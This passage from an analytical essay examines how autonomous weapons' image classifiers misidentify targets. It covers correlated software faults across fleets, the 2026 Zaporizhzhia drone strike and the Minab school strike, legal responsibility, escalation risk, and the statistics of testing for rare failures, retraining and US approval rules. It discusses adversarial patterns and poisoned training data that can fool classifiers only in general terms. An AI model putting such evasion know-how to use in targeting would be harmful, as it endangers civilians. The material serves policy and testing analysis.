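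The unit that launched the weapon may take more than an hour to notice the mistake. A drone that explodes on impact destroys its camera, and without a radio link it has sent back no pictures. The unit may see smoke in roughly the right place and record a success. Even people surrounded by instruments can take a long time to find a fault. Scharre gives the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve was stuck open, partly because its indicator light had also failed.

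### The same fault in every weapon

Scharre's most important argument is that a flaw in one weapon is likely to be in every other weapon that shares its software, so a military has to consider how much damage all the weapons of that type in use at the time could do together. People, by contrast, often reach different conclusions in the same situation. One person's mistake can kill many people, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of people across a battlefield would all make exactly the same mistake.

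He gives an example of identical machines failing together, though it doesn't involve a classifier. When eight American F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down as they crossed the international date line. Testing had not revealed that the software would fail there, even though everyone knew where the line was.

Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, and each passes one bus a day. In the first case, a different operator controls each drone and mistakes the bus for a target once in 1,000 times, independently of the others. In the second, the drones choose their own targets using the same software, which identifies every bus correctly on 999 days out of 1,000. On the other day, an unusual combination of low sun and wet roads makes it label every bus a tank. The army attacks an average of one bus a day in both cases, but in the second it attacks all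 1,000 on the same day.

| | Independent human errors | One shared software fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average buses attacked per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no bus attacked | 37% | 99.9% |
| Days with at least 5 attacked | About 1 in 275 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Days with at least 10 attacked | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Buses attacked on the worst day in 1,000, on average | About 5 | 1,000 |

The operators' errors cause steady losses that commanders would notice within days. The software has a 90 per cent chance of attacking no buses in its first 100 days, and that record would give its users good reason to trust it.

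Most real cases lie between these extremes. With *n* drones, an error rate *p* and a correlation ρ between any two drones' errors, the standard deviation of the daily number of errors is

√(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ))

This is about 1 for independent errors and about 32 for the shared fault. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises it to 3.3. Drones in different places won't all meet low sun on wet roads at the same time, so their errors won't be perfectly correlated.

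Scharre draws too sharp a contrast between human and software errors, because human errors are not fully independent either. In 2003, Patriot crews had all learned from the same training that the software would not confuse aircraft with missiles. People who rely on the same manual or target list can repeat an error almost as consistently as software does. Scharre's contrast holds better for errors in what individuals see and judge for themselves.

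### Human error and software updates

Defenders of these weapons usually reply that people also make mistakes and commit deliberate atrocities, which Scharre acknowledges. Engineers can also correct a software fault in every weapon at once, while an army has to retrain its operators one by one.

The bus example shows how strong this reply can be. Over 10,000 days, the human operators would attack about 10,000 buses. The autonomous drones would attack 1,000 if engineers found and removed the software fault after its first bad day, and fewer if someone halted the drones partway through that day. An army that cared only about the total would choose the software, unless it expected new faults to keep appearing. But 1,000 attacks in one day could destroy an alliance or start a war before anyone could fix the fault.

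The repair may also fail. Engineers have to find the cause, and retraining a learned model can make it misclassify objects it used to identify correctly. An update can't reach a mine on the seabed or a drone without a radio link, and it can put a new fault into every weapon that does receive it. Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems behind the Patriot's friendly-fire shootdowns in 2003, but Hawley wrote a year later that tests still produced similar incidents.

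Whether software is safer also depends on what it replaces. Kramer (2026), in the New York Times investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that some experts argue weapons should be required to have AI because an ordinary shell or unguided bomb can't detect what it is about to hit. This is a good argument for replacing artillery fire on a town, but a weaker one for replacing an operator who has a clear live picture and time to study it.

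Software may also change how often an army attacks. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, compares autonomous weapons to self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. But he says autonomy also makes more strikes possible and could "make deadly errors at scale". If software halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong target but lets an army strike four times as often, the number of wrong strikes doubles.

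### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. One hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

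Kramer's investigation is the main source for what happened, and it relies on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They told him that operators had programmed the drone, a fixed-wing Molniya, to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, its software selected the exact target, "most likely propane tanks", which it had been trained to recognise. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system had killed civilians. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

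Investigators had several reasons to think that no pilot was involved. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and Meduza reports that none of the group was transmitting radio signals. The drones contained a Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer made by the American company Nvidia. Ukrainian officials said the computer from the attack held code showing what the drone was meant to attack, in addition to the terrain images.

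These pieces of evidence differ in strength. A drone without an antenna has no pilot steering it by radio, but it could still be flying to fixed coordinates. A camera and a computer could serve only for navigation. Only the code indicates that the drone chose its own target, and the public account of the code comes from Ukrainian officials. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins, but that doesn't show what software they ran. The photographed computers came from two other drones that had not exploded, and Meduza notes that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

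The account doesn't prove that the classifier made a mistake. In some reports the drone hit the petrol station, but according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to get round a nearby building and never reached its target. That suggests a failure in flight control or navigation. A late classification error could also have steered it into the wall, but nobody has published the drone's last camera frames or the labels and scores its model produced.

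If the drone had correctly recognised the propane tanks, a better classifier would not have saved anyone. If the drone had also flown better, it might have set off the tanks at a petrol station in the middle of a city and killed more people. The danger came from a target profile for something civilians stand beside every day. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres, though it was not clear why. If the operators meant to destroy a civilian petrol station, the software was carrying out their choice of target.

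### The dispute over Minab

Early explanations of a strike can wrongly blame the software or wrongly clear it. After the American strike on the school in Minab, Iran, many critics blamed AI. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blamed people who had compiled old target lists and missed changes in satellite images.

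A later Bloomberg investigation, summarised in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, reported that an analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database. Some staff at US Central Command apparently expected the Maven Smart System, which combines military data and helps people plan strikes, to detect outdated intelligence. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided by itself to attack the school.

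CNN's sources put more of the blame on commanders. According to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, the sources said senior commanders approved strikes even though the targeting systems had flagged some records as outdated. In mid-October the Pentagon had still not released its own findings, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

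Trusting software too much is a different fault from mislabeling a target. On the current evidence, no classifier labeled a school as a military building, so retraining an image model would not have helped, but connecting the analyst's notes to the targeting database might have.

### Who is responsible

Responsibility for a classifier's error could fall on the operator, the commander, the developer or the state. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) describes the moral and legal responsibility of commanders and operators for autonomous weapons as a "gray area" with gaps in accountability. The paper does not work out how a court should divide the blame, but the facts that would matter are fairly clear.

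Scharre holds that whoever uses an autonomous weapon is still responsible for making sure that the attack is lawful, but that person may know little about the target or its surroundings. An operator who fires a HARM at a particular radar can check whether it stands in a residential district, while one who launches a Harpy has to judge whether attacks on radars would be acceptable throughout a wide area.

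There is a strong criminal case against a commander who sends drones over a town after reading in a test report that they often mistake buses for tanks. If the tests were careful and the drones fail in a way that nobody foresaw, it is much harder to hold an individual criminally responsible, because war crimes usually require intent or knowledge. The state's responsibility is broader. Under Additional Protocol I, a state party is responsible for everything its armed forces do, so it can't avoid liability for an unlawful attack by pointing out that software chose the target.

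Contracts can leave another gap. After the Minab strike, Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". People familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government was responsible for data quality. If so, staff were relying on the software for a check that its maker had never agreed to perform.

It is even harder to assign blame when an opponent causes the error. Amoroso and colleagues warn that altered objects or corrupted training data could lead an autonomous weapon to attack its own side or break the law of war. Additional Protocol I permits decoys and camouflage, so inflatable tanks are lawful. But painting a pattern on a bus full of civilians so that a drone attacks it would be a deliberate attempt to get them killed, and the people who did it would bear much of the blame.

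That would not necessarily clear the side that sent the drone. Under the Protocol, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians. A commander who knew such patterns could fool the drone and used it near buses anyway could still be at fault. If the opponent had secretly corrupted the training data years earlier, the commander might have had no way of knowing, and attention would turn to the developer's security. Amoroso and colleagues want states to make their best efforts to protect weapons against these attacks, but they do not specify what taking every possible precaution would mean.

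They also want a person to act as a fail-safe, because the tiny image changes that have made some models mistake a school bus for an ostrich would not fool a human operator. This works only if the operator sees the bus itself and not just a symbol labelled "tank".

Investigators can't assign blame without knowing what happened during the attack. Amoroso and colleagues favour a proposal by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on such weapons, to make each weapon automatically record its engagements and store the records securely. A treaty body could ask for the records if there were good grounds to suspect illegal autonomous operation. The records would mainly be meant to prove that a person was properly involved, so investigators would also need the sensor data and the classifier's label and score to identify a classifier error. A drone that explodes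 on impact would probably destroy its record unless it transmitted a copy first, which the drones in Zaporizhzhia could not do.

Even an intact record could mislead investigators. Amoroso and colleagues describe an experiment in which software correctly labeled a slightly altered image of a truck, but its explanation for the label pointed only to the cloudy sky behind the truck. An opponent could use this method to give investigators a false account of why a weapon selected its target.

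### Retaliation and escalation

A wrong decision to fire may also provoke retaliation. Scharre's main concern is a drone that can attack several targets and return to base. Nobody sends a Harpy on patrol, because it can't come back. But a government might send a reusable autonomous drone to patrol a disputed area during a crisis. If that drone attacked an enemy radar, it could start a war that its government was trying to avoid, even if it had identified the radar correctly.

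His main historical example is a Soviet false alarm on 26 September 1983, when an automated satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. He was right. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

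Petrov's case shows that a false alarm can come at a very dangerous moment, and that a person with wider knowledge can recognise it. It doesn't show that a classifier's error would cause a war, because the system could not launch anything itself and nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. Scharre also uses stock-trading algorithms to illustrate how automated systems can interact dangerously when they compete, but traders and governments face very different choices.

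There seems to be no public case in which a weapon's misclassification started a war or clearly widened one, but the evidence is thin. The Patriots in 2003 shot down allied aircraft, and allies have strong reasons to accept that such an attack was a mistake. The strikes in Zaporizhzhia and Minab took place during wars that had already begun, so they are weak evidence about whether an error could start one. Nobody has a sound basis for quantifying the risk.

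The mechanism is plausible, though, particularly if many weapons have the same fault. A government whose forces had attacked by mistake could call the other side and blame the software, but a government that had attacked on purpose might say the same. Scharre makes this point about 1983, when Soviet leaders could have called Washington but had little reason to believe a denial. Fifty wrong strikes at once would look planned, even though a single one can pass for an accident. Petrov doubted the 1983 alarm because five missiles seemed too few for a real attack, and that reason would not apply to fifty strikes.

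## How much testing a rare failure requires

In the previous section's example, the fault shared by 1,000 drones had a 90 per cent chance of causing no wrong attacks in its first 100 days. A test of any fairly good classifier can likewise end without a wrong label, and testers then have to work out how often the classifier might still fail. The calculation uses only the numbers of right and wrong answers, so it applies to both hand-written rules and learned models.

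### The rule of three

Suppose a classifier mislabels a bus as a tank with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

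*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials in which nobody had a particular side effect, and warns that such a result does not prove the drug harmless.

To show that a classifier fails no more than once in 10,000 trials, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. For one in a million, they need about 3 million. In the earlier calculation for Iraq, the false-positive rate could be no higher than about 2.2 per million flights if 99 per cent of missile alarms were to be right. Showing that the rate was that low would take about 1.4 million friendly flights without a false alarm, which is 33 times as many as were flown in the war.

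A classifier that meets the requirement can easily fail the test. One that fails on average once in 30,000 trials is three times better than a limit of 1 in 10,000, but it has a 37 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. For a 90 per cent chance, it could fail only about once in 285,000 trials.

If the test produces one failure, the bound is the value of *p* at which one failure or none would occur 5 per cent of the time:

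(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

For large *n*, this gives *p* ≈ 4.7/*n*. More failures raise the bound further.

| Failures | Upper bound after 30,000 trials | Trials needed to show 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 6,300 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 4,800 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 2,900 | 105,000 |

The testers should choose the number of trials in advance. If they plan 30,000 trials and extend the test to 47,000 after one failure, a classifier with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has nearly an 8 per cent chance of passing, instead of 5 per cent.

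### Where testing runs out

The classic papers on this problem concern hand-written software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Running one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years.

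Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how much longer software can be expected to run without failure after a failure-free test, if the observer starts with no opinion about it. After 100 days without a failure, the observer should expect only an even chance of another 100. To expect an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first see a billion hours without one.

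A limit of 1 in 10,000 is much less demanding, although 1,000 drones that each passed one bus a day would still attack a bus every ten days at that rate. Testing can reach limits of this kind, particularly if there is other evidence that the classifier is good. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a cautious method of combining the two. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a strict goal ε, and the method then assumes the least favourable belief that fits this statement. For a required limit *b*, that means a rate of either exactly ε or just above *b*. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the odds that the classifier meets the limit are at least

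θ / (1 − θ) × ((1 − ε) / (1 − *b*))ⁿ

If the limit on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and the goal is 1 in 100,000, an assessor who is initially 50 per cent confident that the system meets the goal needs about 32,700 trials without a failure to become 95 per cent confident that it meets the limit. An assessor who starts at 90 per cent needs about 8,300.

The initial 90 per cent needs a justification, and a manufacturer's reputation is a weak one. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if *n* earlier products all met their targets, the chance that the next one will is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), assuming no other knowledge. To reach 90 per cent, a manufacturer would need eight earlier products that all succeeded and that resemble the new one. The resemblance is hard to argue when the new product is a classifier with a new kind of network, new training images and a new sensor.

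*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, finds that combining road tests with other evidence gives enough confidence when the required failure rate is not too low, but that confirming a very low rate requires a very strong belief in the cars' safety before the first test.

Some engineers reject failure probabilities for design faults because they think the numbers encourage self-delusion. In their later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reply that nobody can compare two ways of approving software without asking which leads to fewer accidents. They also deny having set a universal limit on what testing can prove, although others often credit them with one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its buyers can afford.

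### Frames and flights

Suppose a drone films buses on 300 flights, and testers keep 100 frames from each. If the classifier mislabels none of the 30,000 frames, its failure rate seems to be below 1 in 10,000 by the rule of three.

But frames from one flight, like the repeated looks described earlier, are not independent trials. In 555 videos that *Pack and Detect* (2018) examined, the areas containing objects overlapped by an average of 94.4 per cent between consecutive frames. A classifier that labels one frame correctly will probably label the next correctly too, so the second frame adds little evidence.

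The usual correction calculates an effective sample size, which is the number of independent trials that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the total number of frames, *m* the number per flight, and ρ the correlation between the results for two frames from the same flight. With a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 frames are equivalent to 30,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 594, independent trials. The bound rises from 0.01 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, or 1 in 200.

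| Correlation within a flight | Effective sample | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 2,752 | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 594 | 0.51% |
| 0.9 | 333 | 0.90% |
| 1 | 300 | 1.00% |

Keeping more frames from each flight barely helps. If frames from the same flight have a correlation of ρ, they count as at most 1/ρ independent trials, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a million frames from one flight count as no more than two. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured the same effect in language models that rated each item ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings counted as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

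Adding flights helps much more. If the 30,000 frames came from 3,000 flights, the effective sample at the same correlation would be about 5,500. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) gives an example with 400 hand-labelled texts, a correlation of 0.1 and a measured performance of 90 per cent. The margin of error is 4.3 percentage points if the texts come in groups of 10, and 9.3 points if they come in groups of 50.

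A test without failures can't reveal the correlation, because every result is the same. Testers have to take it from other tests or guess. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends relying mainly on the number of independent units, which here means 300 flights and a bound of 1 per cent. This bound also has the advantage of applying to whole flights. If one wrong label is enough to fire the weapon, the share of flights with any wrong label matters more than the share of frames with one. Even 300 may overstate the number of independent units if all the flights took place over one airfield on three sunny days.

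A clean record can also mislead when failures are clustered. Salako and Zhao show that if failures may come in runs, and the assessor starts with too little confidence in the software, a long test without failures can eventually reduce that confidence. A clean record is also consistent with a classifier that seldom starts to fail but then fails many times in a row, like the drones that attack every bus on one unusual day. In some cases, a few failures justify more confidence than none, presumably because isolated failures suggest that the software does not fail in long runs.

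### Average failure rates and opponents

Even 300,000 independent flights would bound the failure rate only for flights like those in the test. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) therefore states its statistical guarantee for the operational distribution, the mix of inputs the system meets in use. Testers would need a random sample from that mix, but nobody can draw one from a future war. They can at best sample recordings from past operations and exercises, and judge how much the next war will differ from them.

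Rare failures are harder to rule out by testing when an opponent can cause them deliberately. In reliability engineering, a program's failure region is the set of inputs on which it fails. A test of 30,000 independent trials without a failure suggests that this region contains fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the inputs that occur naturally, but an opponent needs to find and reproduce only one of them. If a roof pattern that causes a failure occurs naturally on one in a billion buses, testers would need 3 billion random trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. An opponent who finds the pattern can print it on every truck.

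The overall failure rate is then

(1 − *a*) × *r* + *a* × *s*

where *a* is the share of encounters in which the opponent attacks the classifier, *r* the failure rate without an attack, and *s* the attack's success rate. If *r* is 1 in 10,000, *s* is 60 per cent and the opponent attacks in 1 per cent of encounters, the overall rate is about 0.61 per cent, or 61 times the tested rate. If the attack works, the opponent will use it more often. Testers can estimate *s* for attacks they know about, but they can't measure *a* in advance because the opponent chooses it.

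Worst-case performance over all possible images is not a useful requirement, because a grey sheet over a tank will defeat any camera. A useful requirement has to specify what the opponent can do, such as attach a pattern of up to two square metres after studying a captured copy of the model.

### Choosing the test cases

| Method | How testers choose cases | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
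|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | At random from recorded use | A bound on the average failure rate | New conditions and deliberate attacks |
| Scenario coverage | Some from every condition on a list | No consistent failure in those conditions | Rare failures and conditions missing from the list |
| Stress testing | Increasing fog, distance or clutter | The point at which accuracy starts to fall | How often the weapon will meet such conditions |
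| Red-teaming | By searching for failures, as an opponent would | Resistance to the attacks tried | Attacks that nobody tried |

The number of scenarios to test grows quickly as conditions are combined. Five kinds of weather, four viewing angles, six backgrounds, three times of day and ten kinds of vehicle make 3,600 combinations. One trial of each would reveal any combination in which the classifier always fails. To show a failure rate below 1 per cent in every combination, testers would need 300 independent trials of each, or 1.08 million in all.

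Stress testing works well for a bridge, because one that holds twice the normal load will also hold the normal load. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that this reasoning applies to software, which usually lacks a comparable stress that can be measured. They regard stress tests as a way to find faults rather than to estimate reliability. Image models seem better suited to stress testing, since testers can measure the density of fog or the share of a vehicle that is hidden, but van Woerden and colleagues found that thin streaks can impair a model far more than broad bars that cover about the same area. A model that passed the test with bars could still fail on a vehicle behind a thin hedge.

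One reproducible example from red-teaming is enough to prove that a failure exists, but failure rates from red-teaming are harder to interpret because the team chose the cases. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example in which evaluators flagged 4 of 328 prompts given to a language model. That supports a failure rate between 0.33 and 3.09 per cent for prompts of that kind. But the model could answer the same prompt well one time and badly the next, so the rate that mattered to users was the share of responses that were bad. Nobody else could calculate that rate because the developer had not published the number of bad responses. A report on a drone's classifier would need to give the number of patterns tried, the number of flights for each, and the number of flights on which the classifier failed.

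These methods work best together. Red-teaming and stress tests should come early, while engineers can still fix what they find, and random sampling should come last, on the version the army will use. The result of the random sample can't be interpreted as an average if the red team's failures are added to it.

### Simulation

Simulation can run huge numbers of cheap trials. It can also put a school bus next to a tank in thick smoke without endangering anyone. The software places every object, so the correct labels are available, which is often not true in real tests. Butler and Finelli pointed out that deciding whether an answer is correct can take longer than running the program.

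In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini accepted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment, and the method for deciding which answers are right, can be trusted. Suppose a classifier completes 3 million independent simulated trials without a failure, but the simulator misrepresents something important in 1 in 1,000 real encounters. The real failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,000, even though the simulated trials give an upper bound of 1 in 1 million.

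The trials may also be less independent than they look, because a simulator can produce thousands of variations of one street. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test for language models, has a similar problem because it generates many questions from each maintenance rule. Results for questions from the same rule had an average correlation of about 0.9, which reduced the effective number of questions about 40-fold, to roughly 130.

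Testers check a simulator by photographing real scenes and comparing the classifier's results on the photographs with its results on simulated images from the same positions. Yuan and Zhang did this in seven scenes with their 3D reconstructions of adversarial patterns. By their measure, the patterns' overall success rates in the simulated images were 99.30 per cent consistent with those in the real photographs. Pasting the patterns into pictures scored 93.54 per cent, even though it greatly overestimated their success at close, steep angles. An overall fidelity score can therefore hide a large error in the conditions that matter most. The 3D method also covers only flat patterns in mostly static scenes, so testers can't use it to find out what happens when a truck drives through dust.

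The rule of three applies to these comparisons too. If the real and simulated images give the same result in all of 3,000 independent pairs, the simulator could still be wrong in 1 case in 1,000. Lowering that figure requires more comparisons with real images, or strong independent reasons to trust the simulator's physics, even if the simulator is run millions more times.

Simulated tests are weakest when the training images came from the same simulator. If its 3D model of a T-72 lacks the fuel drums that crews attach to the back, the drums are missing from both the training and test images, and the classifier passes without being tested on tanks that carry them. It may also learn to recognise a quirk of the simulator, such as unnaturally sharp shadows, which helps it only in the simulated test. Camus and colleagues avoided this by testing on real radar images. Testers who can't get real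 images should at least use a different simulator with different 3D models, although the two simulators can share simplified physics.

### Evidence after retraining

Retraining produces a new model, and the old model's clean record doesn't automatically apply to it. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about repairs to hand-written programs. A bad repair can add a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it makes the program. The only way they saw to rule out such a fault was to run the repaired program for a long time. The problem is probably worse for a learned model, because engineers can't read the changes to see which answers they affect.

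Extrapolating from past improvements doesn't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the failure rates of a hand-written program, recorded as engineers removed its first six bugs. To meet the one-in-a-billion requirement, the engineers would have had to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. The calculation optimistically assumed that every repair worked.

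Engineers can recover much of the lost evidence at little cost with a regression test, which runs stored test cases through the new version. If the army kept recordings of 30,000 independent encounters and the new model labels them all correctly, the bound is 1 in 10,000 again. This works only if the engineers didn't use the recordings to train the new model or to choose between versions. If they make 20 versions that each fail on average once in 10,000 trials, test each on 30,000 fresh trials, and keep any that makes no errors, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass.

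Engineers can also compare the old and new models on unlabelled recordings. If the models agree on all of 300,000 independent recordings, they probably disagree on fewer than 1 in 100,000 such recordings overall, so the new model's failure rate is at most that much higher than the old one's. Retraining usually changes some answers, but people then have to label only the recordings on which the models disagree.

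Recordings from earlier trials cover only the conditions of those trials. If engineers retrained the model because it failed in snow, a regression test on summer recordings shows whether it still works in summer, but they need new trials in snow to test the fix. Recordings also can't show how the drone would have flown with the new model, because a different label early in the approach may turn the camera towards something the original flight never recorded.

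### Models that learn in use

Most learned models stop changing when training ends, but a continual learning system keeps updating itself with data it collects in use. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, an opinion article from September 2026, argues that a one-time approval means less and less as such a weapon changes. The article gives no case of a weapon that learned in combat. It says its two examples of attacks by drones without an operator, one in Zaporizhzhia, did not involve adaptation to battlefield data.

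If a model updates every night for 30 days, showing a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for each version takes 30 tests of 30,000 trials, or 900,000 trials in all. If 100 drones each learn separately, the 3,000 versions take 90 million trials. Butler and Finelli noted that when the chance of failure changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for every moment of interest.

Learning also needs correct answers, which are scarce in combat. A drone that attacks a tractor and survives may record the attack as a success and become more likely to label the next tractor a tank. Parked decoys can mislead this learning, as they can mislead retraining. Drones that learn separately end up with different models, so they are less likely to make the same mistake on the same day, but engineers can no longer find a fault once and correct it in every drone.

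It is safer to let the drones collect data without changing their models. Engineers can then retrain one model on the ground, run the regression tests, add new trials for the new conditions, and send the same fixed version to every drone. The army then adapts more slowly and may lose more drones to new camouflage. If it can't accept that delay, it can keep the map boundary, the minimum score and the need for an operator's consent outside the part that learns, so that tests of those limits remain valid when the model changes.

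## How such weapons are tested and approved

Before soldiers receive a weapon with a learned classifier, officials decide in stages whether its test results are good enough, and they can miss problems at each stage. A hypothetical example is an American drone that searches a mapped area for tanks and attacks any it finds without asking an operator, which makes it an autonomous weapon under US policy.

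| Stage | Evidence | Failure that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Error limits for named conditions | An object or condition that nobody named |
| Data review | Image counts by vehicle, season and angle; rechecked labels | A small group of wrong labels |
| Laboratory test | Error rates on images the model has not seen | A shortcut that works on the test images too |
| Integration test | Timing and behaviour of the complete drone | An error that appears only in real terrain or weather |
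| Field trial | Flights against real vehicles, decoys and jamming | A rare error, or a trick that nobody tried |
| Safety review | A list of hazards, each with a severity and likelihood | A hazard missing from the list |
| Legal review | A written opinion, with any limits on use | Use outside those limits |
| Monitoring | Labels, scores and results from combat | An error that leaves no record |

### From requirement to field trial

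The requirement determines what the later tests measure. An army might require that, in daylight over farmland, a drone find at least 80 per cent of tanks and mistake no more than one civilian vehicle in 10,000 for a tank. If nobody thinks of combine harvesters, testers may never show it one, and the drone can pass every test without anyone knowing how it would label one.

In the data review, people recheck a sample of the labels. Rechecking 500 of 40,000 training images gives a fair estimate of the overall share of wrong labels. But for a group of 20 wrong labels, accidental or planted, there is a 78 per cent chance that the sample includes none of them.

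The laboratory test measures error rates on new images. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers such testing, which takes place while engineers can still change the design. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that these technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. One possible reason is that the drone may carry a slightly different model from the one tested. Engineers often round off a model's parameters to make it run faster on a small computer, and this can push a borderline score over the threshold.

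An integration test can reveal faults in how the parts work together that a laboratory test on still images would miss. Suppose the drone flies at 30 metres per second and takes half a second to process each picture. By the time it has labelled a picture, it has flown another 15 metres, and software that ignores the delay may steer it towards the car beside the tank.

In the field trial, the drone flies against a team that uses nets, decoys and jamming. The trial is much more informative if the team may change its methods after seeing what works. Even so, completing 300 flights without a wrong attack does not rule out a failure rate of nearly 1 per cent, as calculated in the previous section. The US Department of Defense's rules for operational trials of AI-enabled and autonomous systems are in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024. The department also has a guidebook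 for the earlier, developmental tests of autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025).

### Safety review and monitoring

Reviewers assess American weapons under Military Standard 882E. They list the hazards, rate each by severity and likelihood, and rate how much control the software has. Software that can cause a deadly accident before anyone can step in gets the strictest checks, which include an analysis of its design and code. That analysis can find the fault in a hand-written rule, but for a learned model it covers only the program that runs the network, since nobody can read the model's parameters and find the condition for labeling something a tank. Reviewers therefore have to rely more on tests and interlocks.

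Monitoring after deployment is supposed to catch problems that the reviews missed, but it may not always happen. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials from ten different military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the project teams had identified risks in operational use, and three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The Pentagon division that helps teach its responsible-AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

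The survey doesn't prove that anyone broke a rule, because the guidelines are a memo, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the projects included surveillance and decision tools as well as weapons. However, monitoring is a formal condition of fielding for autonomous weapons that need senior approval.

### Senior review under Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires enough testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Repeated trials with the same inflatable tank in the same field would not meet this requirement. The weapon must also complete each engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or ask an operator for input.

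Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. For the first approval, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. They have to verify that the design and intended use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials then examine test results, including results against possible enemy actions, and check that a monitoring regime is in place and that lawyers have finished their review.

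They must also verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour. Reprogramming helps when the enemy changes its camouflage, but each retrained model needs new evidence that it works. The Department requires tests after every change to check that critical safety features still work. It requires a new senior review only if the algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The directive does not define "substantially", so it is unclear whether retraining our hypothetical drone on 5,000 pictures of snow would count.

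The directive also makes the research chief responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, but no public standard appears to set such a threshold for a classifier.

### Exemptions and waivers

Four groups of weapons do not need the senior review:

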